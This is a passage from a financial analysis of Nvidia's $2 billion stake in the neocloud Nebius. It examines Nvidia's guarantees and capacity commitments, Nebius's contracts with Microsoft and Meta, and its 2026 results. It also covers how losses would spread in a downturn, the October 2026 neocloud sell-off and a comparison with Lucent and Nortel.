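| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20.0 billion | Third parties, which Nvidia did not name |
| Other lease guarantees | $3.5 billion | AI clouds, which Nvidia did not name |
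| Total | $164.5 billion | |

The $20 billion covers leases that Nvidia has signed itself. They last about 15 years and should begin between early 2027 and January 2029. Nvidia expects to transfer them to other companies. Until it does, it must pay the rent itself, which is riskier than guaranteeing another company's rent because a guarantor owes money only if the tenant defaults.

Adding $7 billion of direct investments brings the total to $171.5 billion. OpenAI's Ohio campus accounts for 61% of that. Only $46.5 billion, or 27%, clearly supports neoclouds. This consists of $36 billion of capacity commitments, $3.5 billion of lease guarantees and the $7 billion of investments. The remaining 12% is $20 billion of leases, some of which may go to neoclouds. Support for neoclouds is therefore between $46.5 billion and $66.5 billion, or 27% to 39% of the total.

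Much of the tally also comes from one August deal, the Ohio guarantees, which Nvidia included in its July-quarter filing although it signed them after the quarter ended. On 26 July, before that deal, the same items totaled $59.5 billion.

The direct investments are harder to check because Nvidia doesn't publish a separate total for neoclouds. CoreWeave and Nebius account for about $4 billion. Including IREN would bring that to $6.1 billion, and smaller investments in companies such as Firmus could make up the rest. If The Information did count IREN, $2.1 billion of the total is a right to invest that Nvidia may never use.

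In other respects the tally understates the money Nvidia may give its customers. It leaves out $29 billion of cloud services that Nvidia has agreed to buy for its own research, some of which neoclouds may supply. This is closer to ordinary purchasing, since Nvidia needs the computing. The tally also omits the shares Nvidia already owns in AI labs and most of the $25 billion it has agreed to invest in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

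The $171.5 billion total shows how large Nvidia's role has become, but it does not measure expected losses, because it combines investments, guarantees and capacity commitments that carry very different risks. The investments are money that Nvidia has already paid or may pay for an asset. The guarantees are counted at their maximum, which Nvidia would owe only if its partners defaulted. The capacity commitments shrink whenever someone else rents the chips.

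### How the figures changed in October

By the end of the October quarter, Nvidia's guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio campus still accounted for up to $105 billion, so Nvidia's other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Some of this increase may be for the unnamed AI lab rather than for neoclouds.

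If the capacity commitments and leases had stayed at their July levels, the $164.5 billion would have risen to $174 billion. The $174 billion is only a partial update, since those two items probably changed too.

Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantees only if a partner defaulted and the contract's other conditions were met. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that it had paid nothing by that date. That record is not very reassuring yet, because most of the $118 billion is for buildings that SB Energy has not finished. The conditions Kress described in November, which she called a clarification of the existing terms and not a new policy, protect Nvidia mainly during construction. Once a building opens and the lease begins, Nvidia depends on the tenant to keep paying.

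Nvidia could probably afford even a large claim. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the October quarter, so the whole $118 billion is less than two quarters of profit at that rate. But its profits come from selling chips to the same industry and would probably fall in a downturn that caused many customers to default.

### Whether Nebius has a guarantee or capacity commitment

No filing described here shows that Nvidia has guaranteed any of Nebius's leases or debts, or promised to buy its unsold capacity. In its March 2026 notice to the SEC, Nebius described the warrant and the engineering partnership but no such guarantee or purchase commitment. In its July-quarter filing, Nvidia reported $36 billion of capacity commitments and $3.5 billion of lease guarantees involving AI clouds it didn't name, so Nebius could in principle be one of them.

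There are reasons to doubt that Nvidia has made Nebius a similar promise. CoreWeave announced its $6.3 billion agreement with Nvidia, and Nebius would have reason to announce one too, since it would help persuade lenders that Nebius could repay them. Nebius didn't describe its July loan or its loan from Citi as guaranteed by Nvidia. However, it reports under the SEC's lighter rules for foreign companies, which don't require it to announce every important contract as quickly as an American company must.

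Based on public evidence, Nvidia has given Nebius only an equity investment, engineering help and early access to hardware. The $2 billion investment is about 1% of the $171.5 billion tally. Nvidia invested the same amount in CoreWeave in 2026, but it has also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

The Nebius deal is therefore one of the milder examples of Nvidia's circular financing. Nvidia's investment may have helped Nebius buy more chips, but Nvidia has made no known promise to pay for unused capacity, so Nebius has to find other customers to rent it.

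## Who pays Nebius for its computing capacity

How circular the Nebius deal is depends mostly on where Nebius's customers get their money. Microsoft can pay Nebius out of its software earnings, which brings in outside money. If a start-up pays with money it raised from Nvidia, the financing is circular, because Nvidia has funded both Nebius, which buys its chips, and the customer that rents them.

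Many AI companies are somewhere in between. Suppose a lab raises $1 billion in a year, including $200 million from Nvidia, earns $500 million from its users, and pays Nebius $600 million. Nvidia supplied about 13% of the lab's $1.5 billion, so its proportional share of the Nebius bill is $80 million, and the lab could have paid the whole bill without Nvidia's money. An Nvidia stake in a customer therefore doesn't by itself make the financing circular, though it comes closer to being circular if the other investors joined only because Nvidia did.

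### The contracts with Microsoft and Meta

Most of the revenue Nebius has under contract is due from two companies that don't need Nvidia's money.

| Customer | Signed | Value | Length | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2025 | Up to $17.4 billion | Five years | In nine stages from November 2025 |
| Meta | November 2025 | About $3 billion | Five years | Complete by early February 2026 |
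| Meta | March 2026 | Up to $27 billion | Five years | From early 2027 |
| Two named AI labs, an unnamed lab and a trading firm | April to June 2026 | Over $1 billion each, on average | One to three years | From late 2026 |

Microsoft's capacity is at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey (Nebius, 2025). The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) sets out the contract terms that Nebius disclosed in its annual report. Microsoft must pay whether or not it uses the GPUs. It pays about $6.96 billion, or 40% of the total, in advance, and Nebius invoices the rest monthly until October 2031.

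Nebius receives the advance payments only as it delivers working capacity. Microsoft can claim credits or cancel individual stages if Nebius delivers late or the service is down too often. Nebius had delivered the first two stages by February 2026 and planned to deliver most of the others in the second half of the year, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

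The contract costs Microsoft about $3.5 billion a year on average. Microsoft's operating profit was $128.5 billion in the year to June 2025, so it can easily pay from its own income. Some Nvidia money could reach Nebius through Microsoft, because Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both. But Microsoft would owe Nebius the same amount even if those labs stopped paying Microsoft.

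Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, signed its first contract with Nebius in November 2025. Nebius (2025) valued the contract at about $3 billion over five years. Nebius told shareholders that a lack of available capacity had kept the contract from being larger, TechInformed reported.

The second Meta contract is worth up to $27 billion, according to Visible Alpha (2026), a research business owned by S&P Global. When Nebius announced the deal, it said $12 billion of this was for capacity reserved for Meta. The other $15 billion is the most Meta will spend on capacity that Nebius fails to sell to anyone else. Nebius's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, fits this split. It was $38.7 billion on 30 September 2026, while the Microsoft contract and the two Meta contracts at full value total about $47 billion.

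Meta has promised to pay for Nebius's idle GPUs if demand weakens. The promise resembles Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment to CoreWeave, except that Meta doesn't sell the chips and would pay from its advertising income.

### How concentrated the revenue is

Excluding the $15 billion ceiling, the Microsoft and Meta contracts were worth about $32.4 billion at signing. Nebius had probably earned around $1 billion of that by the end of September, so the two customers made up roughly four-fifths of its backlog.

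Meta and Microsoft account for a smaller share of current revenue. Meta's first contract should bring in about $150 million a quarter. If Microsoft's nine stages are equal, each adds about $97 million a quarter, and the two delivered by February would add $193 million. Together, these amounts equal 35% of third-quarter revenue. The true share is higher if Nebius delivered more stages by the summer, but many smaller customers were clearly paying too. It is harder to find out how those customers are funded.

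Nebius should depend more on the two hyperscalers, Microsoft and Meta, in 2027. At full delivery, Microsoft would pay about $3.5 billion a year and Meta about $3 billion, together about half of the $12 to $13 billion in revenue that Nebius forecasts. They will pay less than that in 2027 because the second Meta contract begins during the year.

### The smaller customers, including those Nvidia has funded

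Nebius signed four large contracts in the second quarter and named two of the customers, the AI labs Reflection and Cohere. The other two were an American lab and a large quantitative trading firm. The contracts averaged more than $1 billion each, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the August earnings call.

Nvidia has invested in both labs Nebius named. Reflection, an American start-up that develops models with downloadable weights, raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia. Nvidia has also held shares since 2023 in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. Cohere's other backers include Nvidia's competitor AMD, which has no reason to subsidise Nvidia's chip sales.

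The financing is closest to circular in these contracts. If Reflection's contract was of average size, it would cost at least half of what the company raised in that round. Reflection has much less revenue of its own than Microsoft, so it would need new investors or paying users to keep renting on that scale.

However, the amounts are small compared with Nebius's other contracts. Two average contracts come to about $2 billion, or 5% of the $37.5 billion backlog at the end of June. If Nvidia has also funded the unnamed lab, the share rises to about 8%. Both percentages include everything these labs owe Nebius, although Nvidia provided only part of their money. The trading firm presumably pays from its trading profits.

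By November, Nebius had also signed its first multi-year agreements with Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, 金融界 reported. All four sell software or data services to other companies and can pay Nebius from that revenue. Nvidia took part in a Databricks funding round in 2023, but Databricks has a large business of its own.

Nebius said it had signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of the third quarter. Its backlog rose by only $1.2 billion during that quarter, even though it delivered less than $1 billion of the services in that backlog. Most of the $12 billion must therefore come from deals it signed after 30 September, or from parts of deals that accountants don't yet count as backlog.

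The best evidence that the financing is mostly not circular is the money customers have already paid. Companies record payments for services they haven't yet delivered as deferred revenue, and Nebius held $6.0 billion of it at the end of June, according to *Deferred Revenue, Explained* (Sean, 2026). By the end of September it had risen to about $9.4 billion, nearly five times what Nvidia invested in March. A little may have come from Nvidia through the labs, but most almost certainly did not.

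### The third-quarter results and the fall in the shares

Nebius's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, 571% more than a year earlier and 68% more than in the second quarter. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) gives a nine-month total of $1.96 billion, so third-quarter revenue was about the same as revenue for the first half of the year.

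Adjusted EBITDA was $465.8 million, up from $236.2 million in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and "adjusted" means that the company has also removed items such as pay in shares. It shows roughly what a business earns from its customers before it pays for its equipment, so it makes a neocloud, whose main cost is equipment, look more profitable than it is. After depreciation and the removed items, Nebius's operating profit was $50.4 million.

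After interest and a one-off cost of $49.5 million for persuading noteholders to convert their notes into shares, Nebius had a net loss of $37.5 million from continuing operations. The results were much better than analysts had expected, but Nebius's shares fell 16% that day.

The forecast for the rest of the year explains much of the fall. Nebius said that 2026 revenue would be near the bottom of its $3.0 to $3.4 billion range, while analysts had expected about $3.37 billion. The gap looks modest as a share of the year, but all of it falls in the fourth quarter:

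- Nebius's forecast: $3.0 billion − $1.96 billion = about $1.04 billion
- analysts' earlier estimate: $3.37 billion − $0.98 billion for the first half − $0.91 billion for the third quarter = about $1.48 billion

Investors learned that fourth-quarter revenue would be about 30% lower than they had expected and only about 6% higher than in the third quarter.

The new forecast also casts doubt on annualised run-rate revenue, sometimes called annualised recurring revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It was $1.9 billion at the end of March and $3.0 billion at the end of June, and in August Nebius still expected $7 to $9 billion by the end of the year. Reaching the low end of that range would require $583 million of revenue in December. Under the new forecast, that would leave only about $230 million each for October and November, well below the third quarter's average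 of $327 million a month. The two forecasts could both be right only if monthly revenue fell sharply and then more than doubled.

Nebius still had customers, but some of its capacity was delayed into 2027. *Bauverzug* ("Construction Delay", 2026), a German market report, blamed missing power connections. The delays affected the New Jersey project, where a public hearing in August had ended without a vote.

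Delays cost Nebius money even when no customer cancels. At the prices in its third-quarter contracts, a six-month delay in opening 100 megawatts means $1.25 billion less coming in during the delay. Nebius may still collect the money later, but it has to pay interest while it waits, and any chips it has already bought are ageing. In New Jersey, Microsoft also has the right to cancel stages that are late, although Nebius said the customer contracts there remained in force.

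Nebius also raised its 2026 spending forecast on the same day. Investors learned that it would earn less that year than they had hoped and would need far more money in 2027. Shares in AI companies had already been falling for a week, so the results were probably not the only cause.

### What Nebius must earn for its spending to pay off

A data centre pays off if its rent covers the wear on its equipment, the cost of running it and a return for the people who financed it:

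yearly revenue ≥ depreciation + operating costs + cost of capital

Depreciation depends heavily on how long Nebius can rent out the chips. Nebius charged more than $25 million per megawatt a year in its third-quarter contracts and estimated a payback period of 19 months. Revenue over 19 months at that price comes to about $40 million, which gives a rough cost for one megawatt of capacity.

The example below allocates two-thirds of the $40 million, or $27 million, to server racks, following the Bank of Italy economists' estimate. The other $13 million pays for the building and power equipment, which last 20 years. The example assumes operating costs of $5 million a year and a 10% cost of capital.

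| Yearly cost per megawatt | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of the racks | $5.4 million | $9.0 million |
| Depreciation of everything else | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Operating costs | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Cost of capital | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Revenue needed | $15.1 million | $18.7 million |

At $25 million a year, Nebius would make money in both cases, but it can't count on that price for long. If the first customer leaves after a one-year contract and the chips last five years, Nebius could cut the rent by about half for the remaining four years and still break even. If the chips last three years, it could cut the rent by only about 38%.

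The result also depends on operating costs. In the second quarter, the costs counted in EBITDA equaled about half of the revenue of Nebius's AI business. That share should fall as rents rise, because some of these costs, such as engineers' salaries, shouldn't rise with them. But if the costs still equaled half of a $25 million rent, Nebius would need $22.6 million a year with five-year chips. With three-year chips, it would need $26.2 million and would lose money.

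Nebius expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027. ServerNews noted that this forecast assumes a five-year life for Nebius's computing equipment. Nebius raised its prices for older GPUs this year, which suggests that these chips keep their value well during a shortage. But customers may be much less willing to rent a four-year-old chip once newer ones are easy to get.

### How good the evidence of demand is

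Nebius's prices are a clear sign that customers want more computing than they can get. In the August call, transcribed in Chinese in 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), chief executive Arkady Volozh said that contracts of one to three years with AI companies, including the four large ones, brought in $20 to $25 million per megawatt a year. For urgent work lasting up to six months, he said, Nebius was negotiating at an annual rate of $40 to $50 million per megawatt, and sometimes more. Nebius also signs long contracts with investment-grade companies, mainly because it can borrow against those contracts.

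Nebius held its first capacity auction that quarter, and the winning bid for Blackwell GPUs was 15% above the highest price it had charged for that generation. Volozh also said Nebius could have sold all its 2027 capacity on the second quarter's terms but was holding some back to sell at higher prices. That decision looked right by November, when its newest one-to-three-year contracts were bringing in more than $25 million.

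These figures come from Nebius, which benefits from appearing sold out. An auction is also a small sample, and investors can infer little about 2029 from what someone who needs GPUs next week will pay. The prepayments are more convincing, because customers would hardly pay billions of dollars in advance for capacity they expected to find cheaper elsewhere.

Nebius has sold all its available capacity in every quarter since mid-2025, but that doesn't show how much of it customers use. Microsoft has to pay for its GPUs even if they sit idle, so Nebius could keep reporting sold-out capacity for years after Microsoft's need for it had fallen. Data on how much customers use the chips would be better evidence of end demand than the number of contracts.

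The small number of buyers is a more serious weakness. Microsoft and Meta rent from neoclouds partly because they can't build their own data centres fast enough. Both are spending far more on their own sites than on Nebius, and once those sites can meet their needs, they may have little reason to renew. Their current contracts protect Nebius from this for several years. If they then left, Nebius would have to find other tenants for a very large amount of ageing equipment, perhaps while CoreWeave and other neoclouds were doing the same.

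The one- to three-year contracts that Nebius signed with AI labs in 2026 will mostly expire between late 2027 and 2029, while Microsoft's payments continue until 2031. Nebius will therefore have to renew first with the customers that depend most on funding from investors such as Nvidia.

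## How losses would spread if demand or credit weakened

A downturn could hurt Nebius well before its contracts with AI labs start to expire in late 2027, because it needs new money every few months to keep building. It would also hurt Nvidia, because Nebius would order fewer chips and Nvidia's stake in Nebius would lose value. The lost orders would cost Nvidia much more than the drop in the stake's value.

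### From falling rents to fewer chip orders

Lower rental prices would barely reduce Nebius's income at first, since Microsoft and Meta have signed five-year contracts, but they would affect new contracts. Customers who expect prices to keep falling have little reason to pay in advance, and Nebius is counting on $17 to $20 billion in prepayments in 2027. Lenders would also lend less against chips that earn less.

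Lenders could also pull back first, perhaps because interest rates rise or another neocloud fails, while Nebius's customers still want just as much computing. But weaker demand and tighter credit are hard to separate. In July, The Information quoted a bond investor who was comfortable funding unfinished data centres "because the demand is behind it". An investor who lends for that reason will stop when the demand looks doubtful. In April, debt linked to data-centre companies, including CoreWeave, fell after a report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and sales (Treasury & Risk, 2026).

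Borrowing lets a little equity support a lot of spending, and this also works in reverse. Suppose Nebius plans to spend $42.5 billion in 2027, the middle of its range, and lenders and prepaying customers cover 80% of it. Nebius has to find the other $8.5 billion. If the others become more cautious, the same $8.5 billion supports much less:

- others fund 80%: $8.5 billion ÷ 0.20 = $42.5 billion
- others fund 70%: $8.5 billion ÷ 0.30 = $28.3 billion
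- others fund 60%: $8.5 billion ÷ 0.40 = $21.3 billion

A drop from 80% to 60% would therefore halve what Nebius can spend. The company would probably finish the buildings it had started and put off buying chips for them, unless it had signed orders it couldn't cancel.

If Nebius cut its orders, the effect on Nvidia would depend on whether other customers bought the racks instead. If only credit had tightened, a hyperscaler with plenty of cash could buy the racks that Nebius couldn't afford, and Nvidia would lose little. If demand had fallen, the hyperscalers would have spare capacity too, and less reason to buy more. Neoclouds with unrented racks would cut their prices to attract customers, which would reduce the value of the chips that other neoclouds have pledged to lenders.

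A downturn that cut Nebius's chip orders would also lower the value of Nvidia's stake, because Nebius's share price depends on the growth those chips were supposed to produce. An employee who keeps all her savings in her employer's shares has a similar problem, as she can lose her job and her savings together. Nvidia's two losses could come at different times, since share prices react within hours, while a cut in orders may take several quarters to reach Nvidia's revenue.

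### Who loses first

If a company can't pay everyone, secured lenders have first claim on the assets pledged to them. Lenders without collateral come next, and shareholders get whatever remains. At Nebius, the July loan and the Citi loan are secured, and the convertible notes rank behind them. Customers waiting for computing they have already paid for would generally rank alongside the unsecured lenders, unless their contracts gave them a stronger claim. Nvidia would come last with the other shareholders, and having paid for its warrant in advance would not protect it.

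The example below uses a made-up neocloud that bought $30 billion of assets with $10 billion of secured loans, $12 billion of unsecured debt and $8 billion from shareholders.

| The assets sell for | Secured lenders get | Unsecured lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| $24 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| $18 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | Nothing |
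| $8 billion | $8 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

If the assets lose a fifth of their value, shareholders lose three-quarters of their money and lenders lose nothing. Shares in indebted companies can therefore fall steeply long before anyone defaults.

CoreWeave's debts followed this order in October 2026. Its unsecured notes fell to between 77 and 80 cents on the dollar, while its term loans stayed between about 98 and 99.5 cents (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*). Investors were evidently worried about CoreWeave but expected lenders with a claim on its chips and contracts to get nearly all their money back.

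### The $2 billion against a year of orders

If Nebius fails, the most Nvidia can lose on its stake is the $2 billion it paid in March. At the rate of profit it reported for the October quarter, Nvidia earns that much in about three days.

The table's order figures are based on three assumptions: Nebius spends two-thirds of its capital expenditure on server racks, the share estimated by Bank of Italy economists; Nvidia receives the full price of the racks; and Nvidia keeps its October-quarter gross margin of 74.8%.

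| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius's planned capital expenditure | $27 billion | $42.5 billion |
| Racks | $18.0 billion | $28.3 billion |
| Nvidia's gross profit on them | $13.5 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Nvidia's stake, at cost | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

Losing all of Nebius's orders for 2027 would cost Nvidia about ten times as much as losing its stake in the company. Even if Nebius stayed in business, cutting those orders by a little under a tenth would cost Nvidia about $2 billion in gross profit, roughly as much as losing the stake.

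These are upper limits, because server makers keep part of the price of each rack and Nvidia could sell some of the chips to others. But if Nebius ordered nothing for a year, Nvidia would still lose about $5.3 billion in gross profit, assuming it receives only half the rack price and resells half the chips Nebius gave up.

Nvidia would lose those orders whether or not it owned any of Nebius. Its exposure comes mainly from having neoclouds as customers, and the stake makes a bad outcome only roughly a tenth worse.

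### If Nvidia had guaranteed the rent

A customer's failure could cost Nvidia more if Nvidia had guaranteed the customer's lease. Suppose a neocloud agrees to pay its landlord $500 million a year for six years and defaults after two, leaving $2 billion unpaid. Suppose also that Nvidia's guarantee covers any of that rent a new tenant doesn't pay. Nvidia would owe almost nothing if a new tenant paid the full rent, $800 million if the tenant paid only 60% of it, and the whole $2 billion if nobody wanted the building.

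Nvidia can lose no more on its Nebius stake than it has already invested. A guarantee, however, requires Nvidia to find cash during a downturn, and it owes the most when data centres are hardest to let. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the amount at stake rises as the customer gets weaker. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity carries the same risk.

According to Parekh, Kress argued in August that other customers could take over the systems, and that Nvidia's commitments would not all come due at once even if large cloud customers defaulted. The second point is sound but mostly concerns timing, and in a long slump Nvidia would still have to pay year after year.

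A guarantee also gives Nvidia a reason to keep a weak tenant in business. Lending the tenant another $100 million can look cheaper than paying its landlord $800 million, even if the tenant has no real prospects. Nvidia doesn't face this pressure with Nebius, where it can accept the loss.

### The October 2026 sell-off

In October 2026, neoclouds went through a partial test of how losses would spread. Their shares and bonds fell sharply, new investors backed away, and Nvidia had to decide whom to help.

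AI-related securities began falling worldwide around 7 October, which Burns attributes to worries about the economy and capital expenditure. Investors were most worried about companies that had borrowed to build. Moadel (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* that CoreWeave fell 7% and Nebius 6% on 8 October, while cloud software companies barely moved.

The worst day was 14 October, when CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%. The evening before, a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields spread widely on X after the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted it (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). On the morning of the 14th, inflation figures came in higher than expected and briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, still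 found the immediate cause "tough to pinpoint". CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market was acting irrationally.

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer at today's price would earn if the company paid everything it owed, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave sold the bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The average for all bonds with low credit ratings was 8.41%. CoreWeave's interest payments on its existing debt did not change, but a new $1 billion loan at 15% would cost it $150 million a year in interest, compared with about $97 million at June's rate.

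Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15 to 20% in a week, according to Parekh. Reuters reported a larger fall for CoreWeave, of more than 25% in the five trading days to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). Shares in companies that supply neoclouds also fell. Deutscher reported that the server maker Dell lost 11.3% and the chip maker AMD 5.7% on 14 October, though neither had announced any lost orders.

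New share sales also struggled. Firmus cancelled its listing within three days of starting to market it, and Parekh reports that Lambda, another neocloud backed by Nvidia, also cancelled or postponed its listing. Elice, a South Korean neocloud, did list after investors asked for almost 400 times as many shares as it was offering. But it had set the price just before the sell-off, and the shares fell 32% on their first day.

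The failed listings matter because a neocloud that can't borrow has to sell shares instead. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Burns that this becomes "the natural choice" when yields rise so far. It is also expensive. In April CoreWeave sold shares to the trading firm Jane Street at $109 each. Raising $3 billion would have taken about 28 million shares at that price, and 62.5 million at the early-December price of $48.

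The sell-off tested credit much more than demand. Burns mentions one cancelled contract, for a British data centre Microsoft had planned to use, but rents and orders did not fall generally. Nebius raised its spending plans in November, and CoreWeave kept its forecast of $37 to $39 billion in capital expenditure for 2026. So Nvidia's stakes lost value while its customers kept buying chips.

More expensive credit alone would not have made Nebius's newest contracts unprofitable. In the earlier example of a megawatt that costs $40 million to build, with chips that last five years, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 16% increases the revenue needed each year from $15.1 million to $17.5 million. That is still well below the $25 million that Nebius was charging. Nebius would be in more danger if lenders refused to lend at all.

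### Whether Nvidia stepped in, and how far prices recovered

Nvidia's response was selective. It discussed putting more money into Firmus, but Huang said in mid-October that CoreWeave would not need another backstop, according to Parekh. In November Kress promised "a very strong look" at the customers Nvidia helps to finance. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026) reported that CoreWeave, IREN and Nebius shares rose 9 to 11% in late trading that evening, which suggests that investors had expected worse.

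CoreWeave's largest new equity funding came from one of its customers, Jane Street. On 7 December, Jane Street agreed to pay $3 billion for shares and pre-funded warrants at $60 each, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*. That was 25% above the market price, but Jane Street also received warrants to buy another 50 million shares at $95, and part of the premium presumably paid for those. CoreWeave also arranged a $4.3 billion loan backed by customer contracts. It had said in November that it would not sell unsecured debt at current rates, so it turned to equity and to lenders who wanted collateral, as Yang had expected.

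By then the sell-off was hard to separate from the turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Neocloud shares jumped on 23 November, with CoreWeave up 26%, Nebius 27% and IREN 34%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股新云服务商CoreWeave涨26%* (2026), a Chinese market report. In its headlines that day, the newspaper also reported that Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive. A rally like that is weak evidence that lenders had become more comfortable with neoclouds.

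Nebius traded at $113.47 on 3 December, up 23% in five days, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Shares Gain 11% Thursday as Five-Day Advance Hits 23%* (2026), but was still 23% below its level a month earlier. The shares slipped again the next day. Analysts at Rosenblatt thought the delay at the Microsoft data centre was only a minor setback, but the German report *Nebius-Aktie knickt nach Kurssprung ein* (2026) warned that a clause in the contract meant the risk remained.

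At those prices, Nvidia's $2 billion investments in Nebius and CoreWeave had performed very differently. Its whole Nebius holding was worth about $2.5 billion, a quarter more than it had paid. The CoreWeave shares it bought in January at $87.20 were worth about $1.1 billion, a paper loss of $0.9 billion. Nvidia can easily absorb the loss, and CoreWeave was still buying its chips.

### Lucent and Nortel

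Lucent and Nortel, which made equipment for telephone and internet networks, went through a full downturn 25 years earlier. In the late 1990s, both helped young telecom companies finance purchases of their equipment. By the autumn of 2000, Lucent, formerly AT&T's manufacturing arm, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, roughly 24% of its $33.6 billion in annual sales. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had committed about $3.1 billion, a tenth of its sales for 2000, and had about $1.4 billion outstanding.

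Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to office buildings, was one of Lucent's worst cases. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar owed Lucent about $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed. The court treated Lucent as an insider because it had so much influence over Winstar.

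As in the Nebius example, Lucent and Nortel lost more from missing orders than from failed financing. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer financing in its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years. Its revenue, excluding businesses it spun off, fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002. Some of that drop came from customers it hadn't financed, because established phone companies also cut their spending. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion to $17.5 billion in a single year. Its $27.3 billion loss in 2001 came mostly from causes other than customer loans, such as write-downs of companies it had bought at the top of the market.

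### How close the comparison is

Like Lucent, Nvidia supports young customers who can't fund their own growth, an important similarity. Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did relative to sales. Its July-quarter filing lists $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, which is over a third of a year's revenue at the October quarter's rate, though much of that takes effect only over several years.

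Lucent mostly lent money to its customers, whereas Nvidia bought equity in Nebius. Lucent was better protected if a customer went bankrupt, because a lender ranks ahead of shareholders and may recover something. But customers have to repay loans, and a missed payment can push a struggling company into bankruptcy. Nebius doesn't have to repay Nvidia's $2 billion, so the investment can't bankrupt it in this way and gives it more room to survive a bad year.

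Nvidia is also much richer than Lucent was. Lucent's operations produced little cash even in the boom, and its credit rating fell to junk during 2001, so like its customers, it needed money from lenders. Nvidia's operations generate about $200 billion a year. It could lose its entire investment in neoclouds and stay in business, though its cash would shrink if a slump also cut its sales.

The telecom companies had built far more capacity than their customers needed. By one common estimate, they were using less than 5% of the long-distance fibre in the United States after the crash. Nebius, by contrast, has sold all of its available capacity, and customers have paid billions of dollars in advance. This is the best reason to think Nvidia's position is safer than Lucent's was. But it depends on present demand, and telecom executives in 1999 also had plenty of orders.

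Chips age much faster than fibre, which lasts for decades. After the telecom crash, new owners bought unused networks cheaply and eventually filled them. An idle GPU loses much of its value within a few years, so neoclouds and their lenders would have less time to wait for demand to return. One advantage for Nvidia is that a glut of ageing chips would clear sooner than a glut of fibre, and any customers still in business would need to buy new chips.

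## What the stake shows about an AI bubble

Telecom in the late 1990s is a standard example of a bubble, and people who worry about Nvidia's deals often say AI is in one too. Whether the Nebius stake supports that claim depends on what they mean by "bubble."

### Three claims that people call a bubble

An asset is in a bubble when its price is too high to be justified by the cash it is likely to earn for its owners. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the economist Joseph Stiglitz's core idea that in a bubble, the price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow. A fast rise in price is not enough to make a bubble.

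The claim that AI share prices are too high fits this definition. But people also call AI a bubble to mean that the industry is building more capacity than customers will pay for, or that it depends on funding that could suddenly stop. Any of these can be true without the others. A neocloud could rent out every chip and still fail because its loan came due when nobody was lending. Microsoft could use its own cash to build data centres that nobody needed, without putting any lender at risk. Shares can be overpriced even while every chip is in use, if investors assume that today's rental prices will last for ten years.

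| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the Nebius stake adds |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices are too high | Prices that no plausible forecast of cash flows can justify | Little, because Nvidia paid about the market price |
| The industry is building too much | Idle chips, or rents too low to cover the cost of new capacity | Little, because the stake pays for building but doesn't provide tenants |
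| The financing is fragile | Companies that couldn't meet their commitments if new money stopped | More, because it shows that a neocloud needed equity and that its supplier provided some |

Nvidia's willingness to pay $94.94 a share is weak evidence that the price was fair, since Nvidia also profits from selling chips to Nebius. The later share price is more informative: it reached $299.86 in June and was $113.47 on 3 December. Unless the value of Nebius's future cash flows also tripled and then fell by more than 60%, at least one of those prices was badly wrong.

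It is hard to say which, because the value of a fast-growing company is very sensitive to assumptions. A common shortcut is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

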